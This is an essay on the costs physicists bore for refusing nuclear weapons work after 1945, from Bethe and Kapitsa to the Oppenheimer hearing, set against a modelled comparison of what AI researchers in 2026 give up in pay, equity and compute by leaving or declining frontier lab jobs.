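Wheeler called the shortage of theorists terrifying, but it probably did not delay the bomb. In 1954 Bethe said in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that more people could not have sped up the work between January 1950 and early 1951, because nobody had a design that worked. He was defending Oppenheimer, whose enemies accused him of holding up the project, so he had a reason to deny any delay, but the technical history mostly supports him. In 1950 Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at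 Los Alamos, showed that Teller's design needed far more tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, than anyone had expected. More theorists might have discovered this sooner, but that would not have given them a better design. That came in early 1951 from Ulam and Teller, who were both already working on the problem.

### Why Bethe refused, and why he went back

In October 1949, Teller asked Bethe to return to Los Alamos full-time. They visited Oppenheimer in Princeton that month, and Teller left convinced that Bethe would now refuse. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)*, Bethe says he did decide against returning then, but independently of Oppenheimer, whose position was unclear to him. Later that month, Bethe told the advisory committee that the country should not build the hydrogen bomb.

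On 14 February 1950, Hans Bethe wrote to Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, that developing the hydrogen bomb was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security". He said he would stay out of all discussions of it, though he might change his mind if war broke out. In public he argued that an atomic bomb could still be aimed at military targets, while a hydrogen bomb could only destroy whole civilian populations. He said Americans objected to the Soviet system because of the means it used, and would betray their own values by wiping out Russian cities. He joined eleven other physicists in asking the United States to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first.

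The Korean War began in June 1950, and that summer Bethe agreed to work on the hydrogen bomb project as a consultant. He testified that his main motive was the hope of proving such a bomb impossible. The proof would have applied to the Soviet Union too, and he thought it would have made the United States safer than any weapon could. The hope was reasonable while Teller's design was failing, but it was a risky reason for an opponent to join, because the same calculations would help the designers if a bomb turned out to be possible.

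Teller and Ulam's new design ended that hope. Bethe assumed that Soviet physicists would find it too, and concluded that if such bombs were possible, the United States should have them first and as soon as it could. In June 1951 he presented the design to Oppenheimer's committee, because Teller thought it would be more persuasive coming from Bethe. According to *Hans in War and Peace* (Garwin and Gottfried, 2005), Bethe then spent more than a year at Los Alamos between 1951 and 1953, leading theoretical work on the bomb.

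Bethe returned to work on the hydrogen bomb without ever deciding that it was acceptable. In 1954 he still called its development a calamity, and he later said that he sometimes wished he were "more consistent an idealist". His objection had always depended partly on what the Soviet Union could do, and that had changed. He did not give pay or prestige as a reason for either refusing or returning. He already had a chair at Cornell and a reputation that did not depend on the project.

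Hans Bethe's refusal to work on the hydrogen bomb lasted about nine months, and his return did his career no harm. He advised President Eisenhower, received the Enrico Fermi Award from President Kennedy in 1961 and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1967. In 1995, he called on scientists in all countries to stop developing nuclear weapons.

### Refusal under other governments

Pyotr Kapitsa, a leading experimental physicist, suffered much more for leaving the Soviet bomb project. He joined the committee in charge of it in August 1945 but soon fell out with its chairman, Lavrentiy Beria, the head of Stalin's secret police. In letters to Stalin that autumn, he asked to be released, complained that Beria did not respect scientists and compared him to a conductor who could not read the score. He also thought copying the American design was a mistake. He did not say in the letters that building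 the bomb was wrong, so his case is better evidence of the consequences of leaving than of moral refusal.

Stalin let Kapitsa leave the Soviet atomic bomb project in December 1945, but the following August the government dismissed him as director of the institute it had built for him in Moscow. His fame may have saved his life after he quarreled with Beria. He spent years working at his country house, where he and his sons put together a small laboratory. He got the institute back in 1955, after Stalin had died and the new leaders had executed Beria. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1978, mainly for research he had done before the war.

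Eighteen West German physicists and chemists took a much smaller risk on 12 April 1957, when they declared that none of them would take part in making, testing or using atomic weapons in any way. They were responding to Chancellor Konrad Adenauer, who wanted nuclear weapons for the army and had described the tactical kind as little more than a development of artillery. In their statement, known as the Göttingen declaration, they said that each tactical weapon could destroy as much as the Hiroshima bomb. They also promised to keep working on peaceful nuclear energy. Born, who had moved back to Germany, signed the declaration, as did several scientists who had worked on Germany's wartime uranium project, including Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg.

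Adenauer first said that the scientists lacked the knowledge to judge such matters, then invited some of them to talks. Their careers did not suffer. Hahn remained president of the Max Planck Society, West Germany's leading research organisation, until 1960, and Heisenberg ran his institute until 1970. But West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, so the scientists had no bomb project to decline. Their declaration jointly committed them to refuse such work in advance, which made it harder for the government to start a project. It did not keep nuclear weapons out of the country, and in 1958 parliament voted to equip the army with launchers for warheads that the United States would control.

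### What happened to less famous physicists

| Scientist | What he declined | What he did next | Later recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Wilson | All secret work, after 1945 | Accelerators at Cornell and Fermilab | Director of the leading US particle laboratory |
| Joseph Rotblat | Weapons work, from December 1944 | Nuclear physics, then medical physics from 1950 | Royal Society and Nobel Peace Prize, both in 1995 |
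| Leo Szilard | Possibly nothing, as he may have had no offer | Biology at Chicago | Respected in biology and arms control |
| Norbert Wiener | Helping missile research, from 1946 | Mathematics and cybernetics at MIT | National Medal of Science |
| Hans Bethe | The hydrogen bomb, October 1949 to summer 1950 | Hydrogen bomb work, then Cornell | Nobel Prize in Physics, 1967 |
| Pyotr Kapitsa | The Soviet bomb, from December 1945 | A home laboratory until 1955 | Nobel Prize in Physics, 1978 |

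These careers are a poor guide to what an ordinary physicist risked, even though most of them look enviable. All six men had made their names, or at least impressed powerful colleagues, before they refused weapons work. Historians also have a reason to write about a refuser who later won a Nobel Prize or ran Fermilab. Someone who turned down Los Alamos in 1950 and then failed to find another post in physics would probably have left no record.

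Helen Smith, who studied under Born at Edinburgh, is one of the few obscure refusers whose name survives. She graduated at about the time of Hiroshima, decided never to have anything to do with physics and became a lawyer in Aberdeen. Watkins found her in Born's memoirs, where he also mentions, without naming, another of his Scottish students who left physics. Smith gave up her whole field, which Wilson never had to do, but she did so before she had spent many years in it, and Born reports that she flourished as a lawyer.

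Contemporaries disagreed about how common such feelings were. The *Atlantic Monthly*'s editor introduced Wiener's letter by calling his indignation typical of many American scientists. Three months later, Fenwick wrote that most of them seemed content with public esteem and unexpected pay rises. Neither offered figures, and both may have been biased, since the editor wanted readers to take the letter seriously and Fenwick was a revolutionary socialist. Membership of the Society for Social Responsibility in Science, founded by pacifists in 1949, gives a rough idea of the numbers. The society asked scientists and engineers to abstain from work they considered destructive, and although Albert Einstein joined, it attracted only hundreds of members.

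Many others may have had doubts but no other job to go to. Dissent's *Arms and the Man* argued that military agencies directly or indirectly subsidised most jobs in science, though nobody was bribing scientists to do weapons research. A physicist in such a job might never receive a clear offer of weapons work to refuse.

Governments still built the weapons without the physicists who declined. The Soviet Union had its atomic bomb four years after the war, without Kapitsa. The United States tested its first full hydrogen bomb on 1 November 1952, less than three years after Truman's decision, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953. Few scientists were needed to continue the work, although Watkins is right that nobody could have built the bomb if every scientist had refused. Eight theorists kept the work at Los Alamos going in 1946, and the laboratory had 35 by the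 end of 1950, without Schwinger or Feynman.

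## Pay, research money and political risk for physicists after 1945

Physicists who turned down weapons work around 1950 usually gave up little pay, because universities and companies wanted to hire more physicists than they could find. They could also do much of the most exciting research in their field without a security clearance. The political risks were serious, but they fell mainly on people whom investigators suspected of Communist ties, including some who had willingly helped build the atomic bomb.

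### What physicists earned

The best pay figures come from Sharp and Wood's *Earnings of Physicists, 1951*, based on a survey in which 4,875 working physicists reported their professional income. That income includes consulting fees, royalties and pay for extra teaching as well as salaries. The table gives medians for physicists with doctorates.

| Age | Universities | Government | Private industry | Industry ÷ universities |
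|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | $6,400 | $8,000 | $8,000 | 1.25 |
| 25–29 | $4,700 | No figure | $5,900 | 1.26 |
| 35–39 | $6,600 | $8,300 | $8,600 | 1.30 |
| 45–49 | $7,300 | $9,300 | $11,100 | 1.52 |
| 50–54 | $7,500 | $8,600 | $12,200 | 1.63 |

The typical physicist at a university earned 20% less than one in industry. The gap was wider for older physicists, partly because universities and government agencies seldom paid more than $10,000 or $12,000. The industry figures include self-employed consultants, who may account for some of the highest incomes.

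In 1948 the median salary for people with doctorates in physics and electronics was $5,040 in universities, $7,400 in government and $7,350 in industry. Government and industry salaries were thus nearly 1.5 times those in universities, though almost half of those in universities had some outside income, which made up part of the difference.

The higher government pay was of little use to a physicist who objected to all military research. The Department of Defense employed more than three-quarters of the roughly 3,000 federal physicists in 1951, according to *Employment Outlook for Physicists* (Seltzer and Cain, 1953). Industry was a better option, though many companies also had military contracts.

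Evidence on pay in the weapons laboratories is thin. The University of California ran Los Alamos for the government, so physicists there may have appeared in the 1951 survey as university staff. The most useful source is Truslow and Smith (1961), *Manhattan District History, Project Y, The Los Alamos Project*, an official history written in 1946 and 1947. It has no table of physicists' salaries, but it describes universities and companies offering Los Alamos scientists considerable raises to leave. The laboratory repeatedly waived wartime pay limits, then introduced a better pay scale in February 1946. Even so, many of the scientists who stayed had higher offers elsewhere, so for them W, the pay a person gives up by refusing, was negative.

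Los Alamos also made leaving more expensive. During the war it had paid for people's travel home whenever they left. In May 1946 it announced that it would stop doing this for most staff on 1 September, and people who had been putting off deciding whether to leave made up their minds.

The laboratory did pay extra for one unpopular job, working on the 1946 tests of atomic bombs against ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Few scientists cared about the ordnance work, many doubted that they would learn enough to justify the effort, and the job would probably require going overseas. The premium was therefore a compensating wage differential, but Truslow and Smith don't mention moral objections among the reasons for it.

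### Why other employers wanted physicists

American universities awarded 148 doctorates in physics in 1940, 399 in 1950 and about 525 in 1952, but there was still a shortage of physicists in 1953. Seltzer and Cain report that the industrial laboratories surveyed employed about 800 physicists in 1938 and nearly 3,000 in 1950. In 1951 nearly half of the country's 4,971 graduate students in physics had paid university work as teaching or research assistants.

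Until at least mid-1953, the draft authorities let all qualified graduate students defer their service, so they didn't have to work on weapons to avoid the Korean War.

The GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education, helped every field grow. But the historian David Kaiser (2020) found that physics doctorates grew twice as fast as doctorates in all other fields combined. The share of Americans in their late twenties was falling at the time, so a larger supply of young people can't explain the boom. Kaiser points to deliberate policies and incentives. Officials spoke of "scientific manpower" and wanted enough trained physicists for the Cold War.

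Employers competed for physicists with more than money. In many job advertisements in the magazine *Physics Today*, they promised a comfortable suburban life for a man and his family and said little about the research or the equipment.

These opportunities were mostly for white men. Women's share of undergraduate physics degrees fell from about 16% in the 1930s to about 4% after the war. Kaiser also found an advertisement for an instructor at the US Naval Academy that limited applications to white American men. The head of physics at Berkeley, then the country's largest graduate programme in the subject, wrote that it had never had a Black graduate student. A woman or a Black physicist who refused a weapons job could expect far fewer alternatives than the figures for the whole profession suggest.

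The boom ended around 1970. Kaiser (2012) compares it to a speculative bubble in which enrolments fell as sharply as they had risen. But a physicist who refused weapons work in 1950 had many years before then to find a secure post.

### Who paid for the research

Before the war, universities and private foundations paid for most academic physics. Afterwards the money came mainly from the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which the navy set up in 1946, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the bomb programme in January 1947. In *Physics between war and peace*, Peter Galison writes that the change left no part of science funding as it had been.

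According to Seltzer and Cain, federal spending on research and development in all fields rose from $370 million in 1941 to $2.24 billion in 1952. Universities and other non-profit institutions carried out $420 million of research in 1952, but paid for only about a fifth of it. Funding for basic physics grew even faster. Kaiser reports that it increased 25-fold over the fifteen years starting just before the war.

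The Office of Naval Research let most of the scientists it supported propose their own problems and publish the results, so a physicist could take its money without designing weapons or doing secret work. By the end of the 1940s it was paying for about 1,200 projects at some 200 universities. The navy wanted both new knowledge and good relations with scientists it might need in another war.

### Large machines on open campuses

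When the war ended, Los Alamos had no better accelerators than the universities, and it had borrowed several of theirs. Wisconsin took back a large Van de Graaff machine, which uses high voltage to accelerate particles, and the laboratory had to start building a replacement. An experimental physicist could return to a university in 1946 and find the equipment there too.

ONR and the AEC then paid for much bigger machines. The navy supported accelerators at Cornell, Chicago and Columbia, among other universities. The AEC paid for the Bevatron at Berkeley and the Cosmotron at Brookhaven, a Long Island laboratory run by a group of universities. Brookhaven did some secret work, but physicists published its accelerator results openly, and researchers from other institutions could apply to use the machine.

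Particle physicists made rapid progress with this equipment. By the early 1950s, Kaiser says, they joked that someone discovered a new particle every month. Because these experiments had no direct use in weapons, a physicist could refuse weapons work and still do some of the most admired research of the time. K, the value of the equipment and research a person loses by refusing, was therefore small for many experimenters. It was smaller still for theorists, who needed little more than paper and colleagues.

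Reactors were much harder to use. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government kept ownership of reactors and their fuel, and much of the information about reactor design was secret. North Carolina State became the first university to run its own reactor in 1953. Los Alamos had built a reactor that used plutonium and fast neutrons, but a physicist without a clearance could do far less research on either.

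Working for a university did not guarantee civilian work. *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017) quotes the historian Stuart Leslie on new laboratories that universities managed for the military and the AEC. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory worked on air defence, the University of California's Livermore laboratory on nuclear weapons, and Stanford's Applied Electronics Laboratory on electronic countermeasures. A physicist who wanted to avoid military work had to ask which laboratory and contract a job involved.

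### Whether military money redirected physics

Paul Forman argued in 1987 that military money had changed what American physicists studied. Kaiser (2020), in *Cold War Classroom*, cites his estimates that defence-related agencies supplied 96% of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954. The share rose even though Congress had created the civilian National Science Foundation in 1950. Forman thought physicists still felt independent but had lost much of their actual independence. They could choose their own problems, but the military paid generously for work on new techniques and devices, so more physicists chose such problems.

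Daniel Kevles disagreed with Forman in *Cold war and hot physics*. He accepted that defence agencies were the main patrons of civilian science from 1945 to 1957, and that physics became part of a national security network. But he also described the field as flourishing and diversifying under their patronage, in particle physics as well as in electronics. He objected that Forman seemed to assume physics had a true course and that the money had diverted it. Physicists also had some influence over their patrons. From 1951 a Science Advisory Committee gave them access to the White House, which they used to speed up the missile programme, among other things.

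The two historians partly disagree about what counts as military. Forman's percentages include funding from the AEC, which made nuclear weapons but also paid for the Bevatron, a particle accelerator. Almost all academic physics was military if particle physics counts because of who funded it, but the share was much smaller if only work with a military use counts. Nobody has a comparable figure for the narrower definition.

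The invention of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, gives each of them some support. In 1951 the armed forces wanted shorter radio waves to fit radar into submarines, tanks and missiles. Physicists wanted the same waves to study molecules, as Invention & Technology's *Amazing Light* explains. Charles Townes, one of these physicists, thought of the maser that year. He was a professor at Columbia, where a joint programme of the armed services supported the former wartime radar laboratory. Military interest brought money and attention to the problem, as Forman would expect, but Townes also had his own scientific reasons for working on it.

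*Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) examines the papers of physicists in quantum electronics and quantum optics, the fields that historians on Forman's side cite most often. It finds that the same people worked on military devices and fundamental problems at the same time. This is good evidence against the idea that device work drove out fundamental research, but it can't show what these physicists would have studied with different funding.

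Military demand for physicists may also have changed physics itself by changing how it was taught. Kaiser argues that as classes grew, American teachers of quantum mechanics spent less time on its philosophical puzzles and more on calculations, which were easier to teach and mark in large numbers.

For someone deciding whether to refuse, the dispute matters most if he objected to more than designing weapons.

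| What the physicist refused | What he could still do | What he gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Designing weapons | Most work in universities and industry, including experiments on large accelerators | Jobs in weapons design |
| All secret work | Open research at universities and some national laboratories | Many government and industrial jobs, and most reactor research |
| All money from the military and the AEC | Teaching, theory, small experiments and some commercial research | Nearly all large experiments |

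In Kevles's view, a physicist who refused only weapons design could accept navy money and still largely control his research. Wilson did roughly this at Cornell. In Forman's view, that physicist was still helping to build the science and train the people that the military wanted.

A physicist who refused defence money as well as weapons work would have had very little funding available. If funding grew 25-fold and 98% of it came from defence-related agencies, the remaining 2% was equal to about half of the whole prewar budget. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures may not cover the same research. But universities were producing more than three times as many new doctorates a year as in 1940, so many more people would have had to share that money. Physicists were free to refuse weapons work largely because most of them didn't object to where their funding came from.

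### Loyalty investigations

In 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal employees, and the AEC investigated everyone who needed access to its secrets. The House Un-American Activities Committee, which looked for Communists, could question anybody. In *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999), the historian Jessica Wang describes how scientists could come under suspicion for supporting arms control, cooperation with the Soviet Union, civil rights or trade unions. She argues that scientists' organisations relied too much on quiet negotiation with officials when they might have protested in public.

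Theoretical physicists were the most frequent targets among scientists. Kaiser (2007), in *“Atomic Secrets,” Physicists, and the Cold War*, counts more than a dozen cases between 1948 and 1954, all connected to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had taught many of the leading young theorists at Berkeley. That is a very small share of the roughly 15,000 physicists then working in the United States, but the danger was much greater for those who had been Oppenheimer's left-wing students before the war.

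Some of them lost their jobs. David Bohm refused to answer the House committee's questions in 1949, and the government prosecuted him for contempt of Congress. A court acquitted him in 1951, but Princeton did not renew his appointment. He took a post in Brazil, where American officials confiscated his passport. Rossi Lomanitz, another former student, lost his teaching job and worked for a time as a railway labourer in Oklahoma.

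Physicists who had worked on weapons could still lose their jobs over their politics. Frank Oppenheimer, Robert's younger brother, had worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos. In 1949 he admitted that he had once belonged to the Communist Party, after earlier denying it, and had to leave the University of Minnesota. He couldn't find another post in physics and spent most of the next decade as a cattle rancher in Colorado.

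Edward Condon had also worked on the wartime bomb project, and he was directing the National Bureau of Standards when the House committee attacked him in 1948. Officials cleared him repeatedly, and in 1951 he became head of research at the glass company Corning. In 1954 the navy suspended a clearance it had only just restored, and he left Corning, which needed a physicist the government trusted even though it was a private employer.

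Congress extended the checks to people who had no access to secrets. After newspapers reported in 1949 that a Communist graduate student held an AEC fellowship for unclassified research, Congress required the FBI to investigate everyone who received an AEC fellowship. A student with left-wing friends could therefore lose research money even if he did no weapons work.

By comparison, physicists who refused weapons work but had no left-wing ties suffered little, as Wilson's career shows. Bethe even kept his clearance after publicly opposing the hydrogen bomb. Refusers who wanted no secret work didn't need a clearance, so they avoided one of the most common reasons for an investigation.

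Campaigning was riskier than refusing quietly. In 1952 the State Department denied a passport to the chemist Linus Pauling. He had spoken out against nuclear weapons and supported many left-wing causes, and it is hard to say how much each counted against him. A physicist who explained his refusal in public could attract similar attention, particularly if he called for an agreement with the Soviet Union.

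How easily someone recovered from losing a job also depended on why they lost it. In 1950 the University of California dismissed 31 faculty members for refusing to sign an oath that they were not Communists. One of them, the theorist Gian-Carlo Wick, soon had a post at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. Geoffrey Chew, who resigned over the oath, went to the University of Illinois. Both had openly defied their employer, but other universities were eager to hire them. Frank Oppenheimer looked for work in the same market and found none.

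### The Oppenheimer hearing

The case against Robert Oppenheimer came closest to punishing a physicist for opposing a weapon. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance in December 1953. Most of the charges concerned Communist friends and relatives, and false statements he had made to security officers during the war. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and discouraged other scientists from working on it.

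After a hearing in the spring of 1954, a three-member board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The AEC's commissioners upheld the result by four to one, but cited his associations and what they called defects of character. They said his opinions on the bomb were not a reason. He lost his role as a government adviser but kept his post at the Institute for Advanced Study.

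Oppenheimer probably would not have lost his clearance just for opposing the hydrogen bomb. Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi had condemned it in stronger moral terms in 1949, and both kept their clearances. Rabi succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the AEC's main advisory committee. But if Oppenheimer had supported the bomb, his enemies might not have reopened his political past, which officials had known about for years. A physicist with a similar past had good reason to keep any objections to himself.

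Oppenheimer had earlier helped to put other physicists at risk by telling security officials which of them might have been Communists or might be dangerous, according to the New York Review of Books. In 1949 a newspaper published what he had said in private about Bernard Peters, a former student of his who was then at the University of Rochester. Rochester stood by Peters, but he left for a post in India two years later.

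Edward Teller testified at Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954 that he would feel safer with the country's vital interests in other hands. When he visited Los Alamos that summer, the physicist Robert Christy refused to shake his hand, and many former friends avoided him for years. His colleagues had continued to associate with him during his long campaign for the hydrogen bomb. They shunned him for testifying against Oppenheimer, while Bethe and Wheeler, who had also worked on the bomb, remained widely respected.

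## The cost of refusal in 1948 and in 2026, compared term by term

A physicist who chose a university over a weapons laboratory in 1948 gave up about 1.6 years of academic salary over the next four years. On similar assumptions, a new graduate who chooses a university over a frontier lab in 2026 gives up about 16 years' worth, most of it in equity and not counting compute. If she took a job at a top trading firm instead, she would make up nearly all of that money.

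### The assumptions

The people in this comparison are fictional, but most of the pay figures are real. Each comparison covers four years, the usual vesting period for an equity grant. Measuring money in years of academic salary avoids having to adjust for inflation.

The physicist is 32 and has a doctorate. *Employment, Education, and Earnings of American Men of Science* (Shapiro and Wood, 1951) reports that people of about his age with doctorates in physics and electronics earned a median of $4,600 at universities and $6,440 in government in mid-1948. It gives no separate figure for weapons laboratories, so government pay is the substitute here. He gives up $1,840 a year, or 40% of his academic salary, by choosing the university. Over four years, the pay gap, W, comes to 1.6 years of academic salary.

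The real gap may have been smaller, because 44% of scientists with doctorates who worked only for universities had extra professional income, and the median amount was $810 a year. If he earned that much on the side, W would fall to 0.9 years. He had no equity to lose. K, the value of the research he gave up, was roughly zero, because universities had large accelerators and let him publish. P, the legal or political penalty, was also about zero, and refusing may even have spared him a security investigation.

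The comparison uses three AI researchers in 2026:

- A new graduate has an offer of $350,000 a year, the bottom of the range in Anthropic's later advertisement for pre-training engineers. She would also get $2 million in equity, vesting over four years.
- A recent hire earns $600,000, the middle of the same range. Her equity is worth $10 million, but $8.1 million of it has not vested.
- An early employee earns the same salary. She has $20 million in vested shares, which she is free to sell, and another $10 million that has not vested.

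A university would pay each of them $171,000, which is CRA's median for new assistant professors plus a full summer of grant pay. Each values the lab's compute at $150,000 a year, a quarter of the list price of the AI that the median OpenAI researcher uses. The $150,000 is the least certain number in the comparison. The calculation leaves out tax, later grants and changes in share prices. It also sets P at zero, although a researcher on a work visa could face a penalty.

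*OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) quotes a venture investor's pay range for research scientists at late-stage startups, and the graduate's $2 million is the low end of that range. Her whole package averages $850,000 a year. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts Anthropic's average compensation cost in the third quarter of 2026 at $106,920 per employee per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year. That average includes people far more senior than she is, so her package looks plausible.

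| In years of academic salary | Physicist, 1948 | New graduate, 2026 | Recent hire, 2026 | Early employee, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, pay | 1.6 | 4.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| E, equity | 0 | 11.7 | 47.4 | 58.5 |
| K, compute and research | About 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| P, penalties | About 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of refusal | 1.6 | 19.4 | 60.9 | 72.0 |
| Money after accepting or staying ÷ money after refusing | 1.4 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

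The last row counts four years of pay and all the equity each person would own at the end.

The graduate would refuse only if she valued M + S, her own objection plus the stigma she avoids, at more than 19 years of a professor's pay. The physicist's threshold was 1.6 years. If the graduate counts the equity at half its stated value because it is risky, her threshold is still 13.5 years.

There are no such figures for M or S, though S may have risen in 2026. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) observes that warnings about AI risk had reached few outsiders before Jacob Coxon's resignation. The graduate's friends are therefore more likely now to have an opinion about her job.

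### When leaving gets cheaper

The early employee would give up the most money by leaving, yet she may find it easier to leave than the other two. She would still have $20 million, or 117 years of academic salary. Staying would leave her with 1.6 times as much money as leaving, compared with 4.8 times for the recent hire. Economists often assume that doubling someone's wealth is worth about the same to them whether they start rich or poor. If so, money matters only slightly more to the early employee's decision than it did to the physicist's.

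Once her last $10 million vests, E falls to zero, unless the lab has given her more equity. Her cost of leaving then drops from 72 years of academic salary to 13.5, and staying for four more years would make her only about 6% richer.

A university might also offer her a better post. CRA's median salary for newly hired full professors is about $214,000 for nine months, or $285,000 with a full summer. The pay and equity she gives up before the last shares vest would still equal just under 40 years of that salary, instead of 68.5.

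### With a different employer as the alternative

The graduate gives up much less if her outside option is a trading firm. The next table covers only pay and equity and assumes each alternative pays the same amount in all four years.

| The graduate's outside option | Annual pay | Money she gives up, in years of academic salary |
|---|---|---|
| University | $171,000 | 15.9 |
| Typical venture-backed startup | $200,000 | 15.2 |
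| One of the better startup offers | $300,000 | 12.9 |
| Trading firm, as an engineer | $400,000 | 10.5 |
| Top trading firm, as a researcher | $800,000 | 1.2 |

The startup figures are base salaries from Fortune (2026), with a median of $200,000 for software engineers and more than $300,000 for some new computer science graduates. They leave out equity, which might be worth a lot or nothing. The engineer's $400,000 is the average for beginners at Hudson River Trading, according to eFinancialCareers' *The highest paid entry-level engineers in the world*.

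The best trading job closes more than nine-tenths of the gap. If the graduate also counts the lab's equity at half its value, refusing leaves her better off by nearly five years of academic salary, and K would hardly change.

But few people can get $800,000. The average base salary for quantitative researchers in US visa records since the start of 2025 was $190,000, according to eFinancialCareers' *Quant researcher salaries revealed at 30 hedge funds & trading firms*. Bonuses are extra and can be large. Jane Street advertises a $300,000 base salary for a quantitative researcher, plus a discretionary bonus.

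The estimate of the lab offer may also be too high. OpenAI paid beginning engineers about $300,000 on average, according to the same ranking that puts Hudson River at $400,000. If the lab's whole offer were $300,000, choosing the university would cost the graduate only about three years of academic salary, and Hudson River would pay her more than the lab. The ranking covers engineers, not researchers, so it probably understates what a sought-after researcher could get. It also shows labs overtaking trading firms later in a career, with Anthropic paying the most for mid-level engineers ($540,000) and senior engineers ($746,000).

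A new employer would have to pay the recent hire about $2.6 million a year to match her salary and unvested equity. Jane Street paid its employees an average of $2.68 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Pay Pool More Than Doubled to $9.4 Billion in 2025* (2026). But that was an exceptional year, in which the pay pool more than doubled, and a specialist in language models could hardly count on average pay at a firm whose business she would have to learn.

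Working at a trading firm might not satisfy someone who objects to profiting from frontier AI, either. Jane Street owns part of Anthropic, and eFinancialCareers reports that the value of its stake rose by more than $800 million in one quarter of 2025.

The physicist could also have refused the laboratory without losing pay, by joining a company with no weapons contracts. Industry paid people of his age and field $6,520, which was $80 more than the government did. Shapiro and Wood attribute high pay in his field to unprecedented demand for nuclear physicists and electronics specialists. Younger men had more of the new training, and median pay in the field peaked at $6,690 for men in their early forties. Scarcity raised physicists' pay, as it now does for AI researchers, but only by hundreds or thousands of dollars a year.

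### What has become easier, and what harder

| | 1948 | 2026 | Refusing is now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | Losing one could rule out many later jobs | Most lab jobs don't require one | Easier |
| Loyalty boards | Investigated the politics of federal employees | No equivalent for lab staff | Easier |
| Other well-paid work | Industry paid about 40% more than universities | Top trading firms pay more than four times as much | Easier for those who can get it |
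| Savings | Whatever he had put aside from his salary | Millions for many early employees | Easier for them |
| Equity | None | Often worth more than the salary | Harder |
| Ownership of the tools | Universities had large, publicly funded accelerators | A few companies own the frontier clusters | Harder |
| The academic alternative | Universities were growing and short of physicists | Low relative pay, little compute, uncertain grants | Harder |

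These differences affect different people. Trading firms mainly help young mathematicians, while savings help the many people who joined a lab years ago. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026. A mid-career specialist who joined a lab last winter may get little help from either.

The political risks could also return. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). If the government ran such a programme, researchers would presumably need clearances, and P would no longer be close to zero for those already inside.

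### Where the comparison breaks down

The atomic bomb had one customer, so a physicist who refused to work on it gave up no shares. Frontier labs sell AI to the public, and investors value them for what they might sell later. The equity term, E, is therefore zero in 1948 and the largest term in 2026.

Private ownership also changes whom a refusal affects. Torenberg (2026), in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay for a venture capital firm, imagines that a private company built the atomic bomb in 1945 and would let President Truman use it only on certain conditions. He compares this to Anthropic's reluctance to give the government unrestricted use of its models, and asks why anyone should trust a company with that power over an elected government. A physicist who stayed away from Los Alamos withheld his skills from the state, but a researcher who leaves an AI lab might weaken a company that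 is itself restricting the state's use of its models. People who object mainly to military AI could therefore reasonably disagree about whether she should leave.

The two groups also face different moral questions. Physicists in 1948 disagreed about whether the country needed nuclear weapons, but they all knew what the weapons had done to Hiroshima. Frontier researchers disagree about whether their work is harmful at all, and many expect it to cure diseases. Gibbons adds that much of AI's harm comes from people misusing models after a company releases them. A researcher can therefore believe she has done nothing wrong even if someone later uses her work to attack a power grid.

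The 1948 physicist's M is probably closer to that of an AI researcher asked to build an autonomous weapon than to that of one asked to improve a chatbot. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 58% of machine learning researchers strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons.

The year 1948 may also be the wrong choice. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes several studies that compare the present with the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first atomic test in 1945, when scientists knew a bomb was possible but nobody had built one. Researchers likewise expect superintelligence but have not yet built it. On that view, the graduate is closer to Lise Meitner, who declined to join the Manhattan Project, than to a physicist choosing a job three years after Hiroshima. But 1948 is still the better year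 for comparing pay, because most wartime physicists thought Germany might get the bomb first, and they were not choosing between peacetime careers.

### Who compares AI researchers with the atomic scientists

Many people compare AI development to nuclear weapons development, with different aims. Gibbons reports that US Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 and meant it as encouragement. She thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, but finds them useful as a warning against leaving enormous decisions to one person, such as the head of a lab.

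Others use the comparison to discuss conscience. 虎嗅网 likens the eight former lab employees interviewed by *New York Magazine* to Oppenheimer, and asks whether knowing how to create a power entitles its creators to decide other people's fates. Scientific American compares a 2018 protest by Google staff against military work to Meitner's refusal. The Federation of American Scientists, which published *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), has a more direct connection with the bomb. It began as the Federation of Atomic Scientists, and still holds that people with technical training have an ethical duty concerning how society applies their work.

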